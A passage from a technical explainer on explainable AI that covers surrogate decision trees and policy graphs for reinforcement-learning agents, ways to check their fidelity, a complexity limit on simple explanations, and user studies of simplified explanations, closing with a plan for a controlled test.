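The weights above would raise emergencies from 5% of the states to about 84% of the training sample. The third step matters because a tree that makes a small mistake may end up in states that the network never visits. In the video game *Pong*, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for the same procedure without weights. A tree of 769 nodes is still far too large to read, but the researchers mainly wanted trees that a computer could check.

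As with HIGHLIGHTS, one disastrous action can give a state a large weight, even if the surrogate and the network disagree there only about a harmless change of speed. One could instead count only the value lost through the surrogate's own action. Bastani and colleagues show how much this can change the ranking of surrogates. In a ten-move version of their example, the best policy walks left along a corridor and steps down just before the end to collect 30 points. "Always left" matches nine of those ten moves but never steps down, so it earns nothing. "Always right" matches only one move but reaches another reward worth almost 30. It would be the better replacement for the agent but a terrible explanation of it, since the agent walks left. Checking a surrogate therefore means measuring both how often its actions match the agent's and how much value its mistakes lose.

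### What researchers use now

VIPER remains a standard point of comparison, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Saulières reports that another method, MoËT, beat VIPER on both fidelity and reward. *SPOT* (2025) instead describes optimising a tree directly for reward, without copying a network. If that tree then controls the system, there is no separate network for it to misrepresent.

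Other recent work still starts from a network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) turns the network into a tree, prunes it step by step and measures the reward each time, which shows the cost of each simplification. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, divide the states into regions and fit a simple linear formula to the network's actions in each. Their program adds regions where the network's own value estimates are low for the actions the surrogate would take. For comparison, they also placed new regions at random:

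| Task | Network's reward | Guided surrogate: reward | Formulas | Random surrogate: reward | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 161.8 | 154.8 | 56 | 160.8 | 152 |
| Walking on two legs | 313.0 | 226.0 | 117 | 195.1 | 364 |

Guidance reduced the number of formulas by about two thirds on both tasks. For landing, this lowered the reward only slightly. For walking, neither surrogate performed nearly as well as the network, so neither would be a safe basis for explaining how the network walks.

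The guidance could be better targeted. The program ranks states by the value of the surrogate's action, without subtracting the value of the network's action. A state in which the car is about to crash whatever it does would therefore rank high, even if the surrogate chooses the same action as the network.

### Four checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest check and stop if the explanation fails.

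**Agreement on unseen states.** Measuring agreement on recorded runs that were set aside before fitting catches a surrogate that has memorised its examples. The test should use whole runs, because neighbouring states in one run are nearly identical. It should also give a separate score for each kind of action, which would have exposed the missing emergency stops. Rare actions need many test examples, because a surrogate that misses 6% of emergency stops would still get 50 in a row right almost 5% of the time.

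**Deliberately changing the inputs** tests whether the explanation still agrees with the system. Suppose the car brakes when the gap to the vehicle ahead closes, and the brake lights ahead were on in every recorded case. A surrogate that predicts braking from the brake lights could pass the test on unseen drives. If we edit the input so that the gap still closes but the lights have failed, the car still brakes, while the surrogate predicts that it won't. This check catches explanations that rely on a variable that only accompanies the one the system uses. Interchange tests apply the same idea to a network's internal states. The changed inputs should be possible ones, or the check may reject an explanation for errors that could never matter.

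Some methods use such changes to produce the explanation. LIME explains a single decision by making many altered copies of the input, running the system on them and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies most similar to the original counting most. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes how LIME correctly identified a fault in an image classifier, which distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

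**Stability across repeated runs.** Producing the explanation several times shows which parts of it are due to chance. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* reviews evidence that methods for explaining single decisions are often unstable. Repeating the random sampling or slightly changing the input can change the explanation. In one study, adding a constant to the input data made numerous methods give incorrect explanations, though it had no effect on the model's performance. Decision trees are fragile too, because a different split near the top changes everything below it.

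If an explanation varies between runs, one can keep only the reasons that appear every time. But a stable explanation may still be wrong. For example, the driving surrogate might miss the emergency stops on every run.

**A program can search for cases the explanation gets wrong.** The other checks sample cases, so they can miss a rare failure. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on a simplified *Pong*, in which a paddle has to keep a ball in play, and extracted a decision tree with 31 nodes from it. The tree played perfectly in test runs. They then used a program to search every possible starting position within set limits, and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't fail in that case. After they either changed the tree's action there or lengthened the paddle, the program proved the tree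 would never lose.

That search looked for games the tree would lose, not for states where it disagrees with the network. The proof also covers only the tree, so it doesn't show that the network never loses, and searching the network is much harder. In a related test on the full game, the researchers measured how far the inputs could change before the action did. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network, it took between 12 seconds and almost 11 minutes on four states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. For a large system, the practical approach is to generate states in which the surrogate and the system disagree and inspect those with the most serious consequences first. Finding none is encouraging but doesn't prove that the two always agree.

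### Why a simpler account must be wrong somewhere

Better methods can reduce these errors, but there is a limit in principle. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats both the system *f* and the explanation *g* as functions that turn inputs into outputs. The complexity of a function, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. According to Rao's complexity gap theorem,

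if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short. If *g* gave the same output as *f* for every input, the program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would have a shorter program than its shortest program, which is impossible.

The theorem applies only to explanations that predict an output for every input the system accepts. "The rover turned back because its battery was too low to sample" covers only one situation, so it can be both simple and entirely true. The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest possible program for the system rather than with the system's actual size. A network with a billion connections may compute something that a ten-line program could, and that program would be a perfect explanation. No procedure can calculate *K*, the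 length of the shortest program, for every system, so one often can't tell whether a particular system has such a short description.

The theorem guarantees just one wrong answer and gives no information about where it is, how many others there are or how serious they are. Rao separates the worst error over all inputs from the average error over the inputs that occur in practice. The average can be tiny, or even zero. (One of Rao's lemmas denies that it can be zero, but this is a mistake. If a complicated system only ever receives one input, an explanation that gives the right output for that input and ignores all others has no average error.)

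How much error is unavoidable depends on how regular the system is. If a yes-or-no function has no pattern at all, a very short explanation would do little better than guessing, because there is no regularity for it to describe. A longer explanation can do better. One that lists the correct answers for 60% of the inputs and answers "yes" to the rest would be about 40% shorter than the full list and wrong only about 20% of the time. Rao therefore goes too far in arguing that every noticeably simpler explanation of such a function is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs.

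An explanation may be wrong only about cases that don't arise in practice. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary on Rao's paper, gives the example of a program that reads retinal scans, where a simple explanation might fail only for combinations of measurements that can't occur in a human eye. Such errors start to matter when conditions change, for example when a clinic buys a new scanner or somebody deliberately looks for inputs that the explanation gets wrong. A fidelity score should therefore come with a description of the conditions in which it was measured.

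### Explaining more or being right more often

Researchers who summarise agents as policy graphs have tried to measure the trade-off between interpretability and reliability. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) describes these as goals that tend to conflict. The most reliable explanation of a program would be its complete code, while the most interpretable might be an oversimplified and misleading summary.

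To measure reliability, Gimenez-Abalos uses the graph to choose actions and compares this copy's score with the agent's own. Equal scores don't prove that the graph has captured the behaviour that matters for the task, although that is the argument for the test. In the corridor example, "always right" scored almost as well as the best policy by doing the opposite. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add in a fuller paper that a copy may even outscore the agent, which suggests that the graph represents a different policy.

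That paper also proposes two measures based on the agent's apparent intentions. The user lists things the agent might want to achieve, and the program calculates from the graph how likely the agent is to achieve each one from each state. If the probability reaches a threshold *C*, the program attributes the intention to the agent. Suppose a delivery robot spends 30% of its time in states with a 0.9 chance of delivering its parcel, 30% in states with a 0.6 chance and 40% in states with a 0.2 chance:

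| Threshold *C* | Time with an explanation (interpretability) | Chance that it delivers (reliability) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 53% |

With a low threshold, the program can always offer an explanation, such as "it's trying to deliver the parcel", but the robot will fail to deliver it almost half the time.

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied these measures to 830 recorded city drives, each about 20 seconds long. With a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute some intention to the car 75.7% of the time, with a 92.0% chance that the car would fulfil it. As with the driving surrogate, results were weaker in rare situations than on average. The intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crossing applied only 1.0% of the time, and the car didn't fulfil it in 16.4%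 of those cases. They calculated the reliability figures from the graph's averaged arrows, not by counting what happened on new drives.

In one recorded scene, another vehicle cut in without signalling and the car braked. The program's explanation was that braking served a change to the left lane, with a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. The car almost certainly braked to avoid a collision, but the list of possible intentions didn't include emergency braking. The tiny numbers were a useful warning that the explanation might be wrong. Without them, it would have seemed certain, and this is the kind of event people most want explained.

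### Can a false model give understanding?

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a partly false surrogate explains anything. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection. A surrogate calculates its answers differently from the original system and sometimes gives different answers, so critics such as Babic and colleagues think it provides only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works.

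Fleisher replies that science relies on false models all the time. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. There are no such molecules, but students who learn the law understand something new about gases. In a more extreme case, biologists use a model with an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food.

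Fleisher suggests that a useful falsehood of this kind makes the model simple enough to grasp, shows which details make no difference, and draws attention to one causal pattern. A LIME explanation can do the same for a neural network. The driving surrogate fails this test in one important respect, because it leaves out obstacles and so wrongly implies that they make no difference. The gas law is also useful because physicists know roughly when it stops working, whereas someone who sees only "95% fidelity" doesn't know when the surrogate stops working.

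Philosophers disagree about how false a model can be and still provide understanding. Kvanvig, whose position Páez describes, thinks that idealised models provide understanding only "in an honorific sense". Elgin requires only that a model be "true enough", and what counts as true enough depends on the context. Páez sides with Elgin but argues that Fleisher's comparison with science fails for machine learning in several ways.

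The gas law and more detailed theories all describe gases, but a surrogate describes another model. A physicist can improve the gas law by adding terms for the forces between molecules, but someone who kept correcting a surrogate would eventually rebuild the system that was too complex to understand.

There are also usually many equally accurate surrogates that use different variables, so a surrogate's accuracy doesn't show that its variables are the ones that really matter. In one of Páez's examples, a rule for deciding which defendants to release before trial used only their age and whether they had missed court before, and it did about as well as complex models trained on 64 variables. This doesn't show that the complex models relied mainly on those two variables.

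Páez concludes that the value of a surrogate depends on what its users can do with it, such as predict a decision or find out how to change it. This seems right, but Páez goes too far in saying that there is no known truth to check surrogates against, because we can test the system itself. If one surrogate uses age and another uses income, we can change a defendant's age, hold income constant and see whether the decision changes. Several imperfect surrogates may pass such tests, and the choice between them then depends on the user's purpose.

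### What readers add themselves

An explanation that passes every check can still leave people with false beliefs, because they infer things that aren't in it. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mainly to people's tendency to think they understand a system in more detail than they do. A clear explanation can make the problem worse by encouraging people to generalise from it.

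Suppose a program predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack and lists cholesterol as the largest factor. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough, although the list doesn't show what would happen if cholesterol changed. A counterfactual explanation could show that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would bring the risk below the threshold. But a patient who saw only that explanation might think blood pressure and exercise are the main causes.

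Xuan and colleagues propose showing such explanations as a pair, so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other. The second should add something new, may be broader or more detailed, and should overlap with the first just enough for people to connect them. They measure the new information in explanation *Y*, given explanation *X*, as

*IG*(*Y*, *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the amount of intelligible information in *Y* and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount the two share. The formula is more of a guide than a measurement, because the paper gives no exact way to calculate *H* and suggests stand-ins such as the number of variables mentioned. The score is also highest when the two explanations have nothing in common, so designers still have to judge how much overlap readers need.

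Xuan and colleagues think that listing everything an explanation leaves out would overwhelm people. For surrogate trees and rules, the main omissions they identify are how faithful the surrogate is and how the variables are related. The driving surrogate could therefore appear next to a recorded emergency stop that it gets wrong, with a note that it missed all 50 emergency stops. A reader would then be less likely to assume that the car never brakes for obstacles. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested whether such pairs reduce misunderstanding more than a simple warning does, and they acknowledge that two explanations may be too much for some readers.

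## Testing whether people understand better

To test whether an explanation helps its readers understand the system, a team has to give different versions to different people and compare what they understood. Checking the explanation against the system doesn't show this. The result can depend on how the team measures understanding, so the team should choose the measure first.

### What to measure

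The most direct measure of understanding is whether people can predict the system's behavior. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new situation and says what the system will do. For the rover, a question might be "The battery is at 60% and the rock is at w1. Where will it drive first?" In *counterfactual simulation*, the person says what would have to change for the system to act differently.

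In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people both kinds of question. The explanations used a decision tree, a list of weights or both to show how a program sorted wines or mushrooms into two types. People did worse on the counterfactual questions, which require reasoning backwards from the outcome. They also predicted less accurately when they had to remember the decision tree than when they could see it, but this didn't happen with the weights. A test should therefore leave the explanation on the screen only if people will have it in front of them in real use.

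People can predict an AI system's decisions accurately without knowing its reasons. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some participants did so but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Researchers can test for this by asking people to explain the system themselves. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants said aloud what an agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the steps, reasons, formulas and errors they mentioned. Typed answers are less reliable. In pilot studies for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), many online participants wrote too little to show what they had understood.

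If an explanation is meant to help with a task, researchers should also measure how well people do the task and how long it takes them. Workload is often measured with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, in which people rate six things, including mental demand, effort and frustration, on a 20-point scale. Confidence is most useful to measure alongside accuracy, because an explanation that makes people more confident in wrong answers is harmful.

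Satisfaction is the easiest thing to measure, but it can be misleading. In the study where people planned a family's afternoon, the group with a language model found its explanations more helpful but planned no better. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,500 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even wrong ones. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's own ratings matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so the ratings were least informative when the explanations were faulty and a team would most need a warning.

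### Grouping and removal in a classification task

Saribatur and colleagues tested their two kinds of simplification on three tasks about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. In each task, participants saw two examples that belonged to a class, such as cacti that grow slowly, with an explanation of why they belonged to it. They then classified six new examples without explanations. One group had read full explanations. The other groups had read explanations in which the researchers had grouped details (as in "water or mud"), removed irrelevant ones, or done both.

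| Explanation | People | Accuracy, compared with full explanations | Answer time, compared with full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | – | – |
| Grouping | 19 | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| Removal | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | 44 | Higher (p = 0.016) | Shorter (p = 0.018) |

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than it looks. The overall test across the four groups only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and the p-values for pairs of groups appear to be uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Four groups make six pairs, so correcting the p-value of 0.009 by multiplying it by six gives 0.054, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The result for time is stronger, with an overall p-value of 0.001 and a correction for multiple comparisons.

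The paper credits removal with the saving in time, but removal alone didn't significantly improve accuracy or response time. The support is indirect, and comes from people who had both simplifications answering faster than people who had only grouping (p = 0.017). With just 15 people in the removal group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. If removal had raised accuracy by half a standard deviation, the study would have detected it less than a third of the time.

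Confidence didn't change significantly (p = 0.19), and neither did ratings of how useful the explanations were, so the people who did better apparently didn't notice that they had. They did have some sense of when they were right, since average confidence was 80 out of 100 for correct answers and 69 for wrong ones.

The group sizes are a concern. The paper reports 99 participants, but the groups add up to 97, and excluding five of the 103 people who finished leaves 98. These small discrepancies hardly matter, but the uneven group sizes might. One group had 44 people and another had 15, which would almost never happen if each person were equally likely to be assigned to any group. One possible cause is that more people gave up or failed the attention checks with some explanations than with others. If so, the people who remained in each group may not have been comparable.

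### How much time simplification saves

In a 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues tested simplified explanations with a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which the player first has to turn on a switch. The researchers told 28 students which actions they could take, but not what those actions required or achieved. Whenever a student tried an impossible action, an explanation appeared. Half of the students saw the complete state, every unmet condition, and the whole task model. The other half saw a simplified model with only one unmet condition, and each further failure added more detail.

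| | Full explanations | Simplified explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 200.9 seconds | 163.5 seconds |
| Workload | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Contribution of mental demand to workload | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Sreedharan and colleagues call the difference between the groups significant, but they report no significance test and no measure of how much the students' results varied. With 14 people in each group, a gap of 37 seconds is significant only if the standard deviation is below about 48 seconds. The students had up to five minutes, so their times could easily have varied more than that. The workload gap is significant only if the standard deviation is below about 2.2 points, which seems low for a 20-point scale. The results are in the expected direction, but they may be due to chance.

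The user study in Sreedharan and colleagues' 2025 paper is larger and tests each kind of simplification separately. The researchers recruited 180 people online, 30 for each of six versions of an explanation. Participants read a dialogue in which a travel assistant estimates how long a trip to board a flight will take, and the user asks why the trip can't take an hour. The assistant answers with a description of the task model and an example trip. Participants then chose from five options for speeding up the trip, two of which were correct.

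One version used all four kinds of simplification, and another gave the full model. Each of the remaining versions left out one simplification:

| Version | Length in characters | Chose a correct answer | Average time | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 22 of 27 | 238 seconds | 85% |
| Chance left in (no determinization) | 1,805 | 23 of 27 | 281 seconds | 81% |
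| Irrelevant actions left in (no local approximation) | 2,274 | 24 of 27 | 370 seconds | 81% |
| Whole trip instead of a subgoal (no decomposition) | 2,429 | 17 of 24 | 249 seconds | 67% |
| Extra variables left in (no state abstraction) | 3,211 | 20 of 24 | 300 seconds | 67% |
| Full model | 4,596 | 18 of 21 | 394 seconds | 90% |

People with the full model took 156 seconds longer than people with the simplest version (p = 0.0004). Much of this could be reading time, since the extra 3,100 characters are about 500 words, which take roughly two minutes to read. But length doesn't explain all of it, because irrelevant actions added 132 seconds (p = 0.002) and extra variables added only 62 (p = 0.03), even though the version with extra variables was 40% longer. Leaving in chance added 44 seconds and explaining the whole trip added 11, but neither difference was significant.

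The study provides little evidence that simplification made people more accurate. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the fall from 22 correct participants with the simplest version to 18 with the full model as drastic. However, they had excluded nine people from the full-model group for running out of time or failing an attention question, and only three from the simplest-version group. Among those who remained, 86% were correct with the full model and 81% with the simplest version. If we count everyone excluded as wrong, 22 out of 30 were correct with the simplest version and 18 out of 30 with the full model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

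Accuracy was lowest, at 17 out of 24, when the explanation covered the whole trip. The researchers suggest that a longer trip is harder to reason about. But this group read the same task description as the group with irrelevant actions, which got 24 out of 27, and only the example trip was longer. With so few people, this difference could also be due to chance.

The times are also hard to interpret because they include only people who answered correctly, and a bonus for the fastest encouraged everyone to hurry. Still, the full model took two thirds longer to use than the simplest version, and its readers were at least as satisfied, so a team measuring only satisfaction would have had no reason to simplify it.

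### What people miss when it is gone

Participants in Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, compared longer and shorter explanations side by side. The explanations came from a program that uses logic to detect events such as illegal fishing or a coming blizzard. Three rules shorten its reasoning:

| What the rule removes | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical steps that only restate or combine facts | The forecast is for high winds, and therefore high winds are in the forecast |
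| Linking rules, which connect the facts to the conclusion | A blizzard is likely when cold ground, high humidity, strong winds and heavy snow occur together |
| Background knowledge | 35 degrees is more than 25 degrees |

The researchers recruited 123 people online and kept 111 of them in the study. Five experts with a defence background also took part. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on five questions, such as whether they understood why the program had made its prediction.

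Few people missed the logical steps when they were removed, and 65% said that including them added no helpful information. But when the researchers also removed the linking rules, the average rating for understanding fell from 5.97 to 5.35 (p = 0.005), and for trustworthiness from 5.97 to 5.18. One participant called an explanation without these rules "disjointed". Participants found some background facts more useful than others. They thought the comparison of temperatures was too obvious to mention, but information about humidity helped them understand a prediction of asthma caused by a thunderstorm.

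The experts also disliked repetition and liked the linking rules. One pointed out that the program's definition of illegal fishing didn't require any fish, so its conclusion made no sense without that definition.

Blom and colleagues conclude that people judge explanations by their coherence, meaning how well the causes fit together. This seems right, though the experiment doesn't completely separate coherence from length, because adding a linking rule also makes an explanation longer. The best evidence that coherence matters more than length is that the repeated logical steps added a lot of text but hardly affected the ratings. The paper's summary reports no significant difference on any question for this comparison, but in the detailed results people rated the repetitive version as significantly more complete and detailed (p = 0.018 for both).

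The researchers acknowledge that the study measured only what people liked. It didn't test whether the linking rules helped anyone predict what the program would do or make a better decision. But the rules appeared as footnotes, so keeping them doesn't have to lengthen the main explanation.

### The case for more detail

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) make a well-known argument against oversimplifying. They built a program that recommends music and varied how much of the program an explanation covered (completeness) and how truthfully each part described it (soundness). Soundness in this sense is closer to fidelity than to the soundness condition for task models. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had chosen it.

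Three of the four people who understood the program best had received the most complete and truthful explanations. People who got truthful but incomplete explanations were among those who understood it least. A third group got complete but crude explanations, which attributed each song to a single feature. The three people who trusted their explanations least were in this group, and one of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness.

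These results are only suggestive, because the study had 17 participants in four groups and no significance tests. The participants also spent up to two hours with a researcher, which is much more time than most people would spend on a song recommendation.

Newer work partly supports the argument. Baer and colleagues tested with 200 people whether less truthful explanations make an AI's decisions harder to predict. A simulated AI sorted graphs into two classes based on one section of each graph, and a highlight was meant to show which section. The highlight overlapped with the correct section by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. They did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. People may therefore tolerate small inaccuracies, though a slightly misplaced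 highlight is probably less harmful than a surrogate that misses every emergency stop.

More recent studies also support completeness. Including uncertain conditions in Boggess and colleagues' answers about teams of robots helped people predict the robots' behavior, and people rated these answers higher on every measure despite the added complexity. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, found no consistent link between longer responses and greater difficulty. Among hard-to-read responses in conversations about finance, longer ones were less likely to be misunderstood. This is only a correlation, but the extra text may have explained the difficult terms.

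*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), by contrast, describes an earlier experiment in which people had to check whether a system's output agreed with an explanation. Any increase in complexity made them slower and less satisfied.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers cut. Removing irrelevant actions or repeated facts saves the reader work, but removing a linking rule adds work because the reader has to guess the connection. Crude explanations, like the ones that mentioned only loudness, replace the real reasons with something simpler and less true. All of these changes make an explanation shorter, so length alone is a poor guide to whether people will understand it.

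Grouping can help because it shows which differences don't matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports a related result. Counterfactual explanations of estimated house prices significantly improved understanding, compared with no explanation, when they gave a range of values but not when they gave a single value. This doesn't prove that ranges are better than single values, because the improvement from single values could have fallen just short of significance. But a range gives people information that a single value lacks.

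Task difficulty matters too. In the travel study, most people found a correct answer with every version, so simplification could do little to improve accuracy, and the versions differed mainly in how long people took. Baer and colleagues' task was so hard that many people couldn't predict the AI well even with perfect highlighting. Simplification is probably most likely to improve accuracy on tasks of medium difficulty.

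It also matters whether people have to use the explanation or only judge it. Participants in *Explainable agency* could appreciate extra detail without having to use it, whereas those in the 2018 experiment had to use every part. This can't be the whole reason, though, because people in the travel study had to use the full model and still liked it.

The last factor is prior knowledge. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people how an algorithm had ranked a set of social media posts, then asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. Across 25 algorithms, people predicted well if the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it as they would. They could do this even for complex algorithms that used language models, while some simple ones that counted words were almost impossible to predict.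 A short explanation can therefore fail, as it did for the patient who had never heard of Marfan syndrome. Experts may need fewer linking rules because they can supply the connections themselves, but only if the program uses terms as they do, which wasn't the case for illegal fishing.

### A test a team could run

Suppose a team wants to replace the full explanation of a delivery robot's decisions with a simplified one. It could test the change as follows:

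1. Write 12 questions. Six ask what the robot will do in a new situation, and six ask what would have to change for it to act differently. Some should cover rare situations, where a simplified explanation is most likely to be wrong. Others should have the answer "it won't". Saribatur and colleagues' participants had seen only examples that belonged to the class, and they were right about 82% of new examples that belonged but only 70% of those that didn't.
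2. Prepare two versions that differ in one respect, such as the number of variables, and check both against the robot's behaviour. The difference should be obvious. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), 10 of 16 participants thought that five levels of complexity needed to be more distinct. In one part of *Mind the Prompt* (2026), only about half of the responses correctly identified the type of user an explanation was meant for.
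3. Recruit people who resemble the real users and ask what they already know about such robots. Give them an attention check before assigning them to a version, so that the check can't remove more people from one group than the other. Then assign them at random in equal numbers.
4. Record how long each person spends on the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often spent very little time on explanations, and a comparison is worthless if nobody reads them.
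5. Record the answer, time and confidence for every question, then ask about workload and satisfaction. Choose the share of correct answers as the main measure before the test starts. Count people who give up as having answered the remaining questions wrongly.

The number of people needed depends on *d*, the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the size of each group should be about

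*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

Saribatur and colleagues' results for grouping provide a starting point for estimating the sample size. Their test statistic for accuracy was 2.75, with 19 people in each group, so *d* was 2.75 × √(1/19 + 1/19) = 0.89. An effect that large would require only 20 people per group. But small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so it's safer to plan for an effect half as large. With *d* = 0.45, each group needs 78 people, or 156 in total. The travel study lost 30 of its 180 participants. To allow for the same rate of loss, the team would need to recruit 188 people.

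If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a *d* of 0.45 is a difference of 9 points, or about one more correct answer out of 12. Adding a third group that receives no explanation would show whether either version helps at all, and would raise the number of people to recruit to 281.

The team may only want to check that the simplified version is no worse and saves time. A non-significant difference in accuracy doesn't show that it is no worse, because a small study can miss a large loss. The team should decide in advance how large a loss it would accept, say 9 points, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. With 78 people per group, the interval extends about 6 points either side of the result. If the simplified version scores 1 point lower, the interval runs from −7 to +5, and the team can adopt it. If it scores 4 points lower, the interval runs from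 −10 to +2, so the loss could exceed 9 points.
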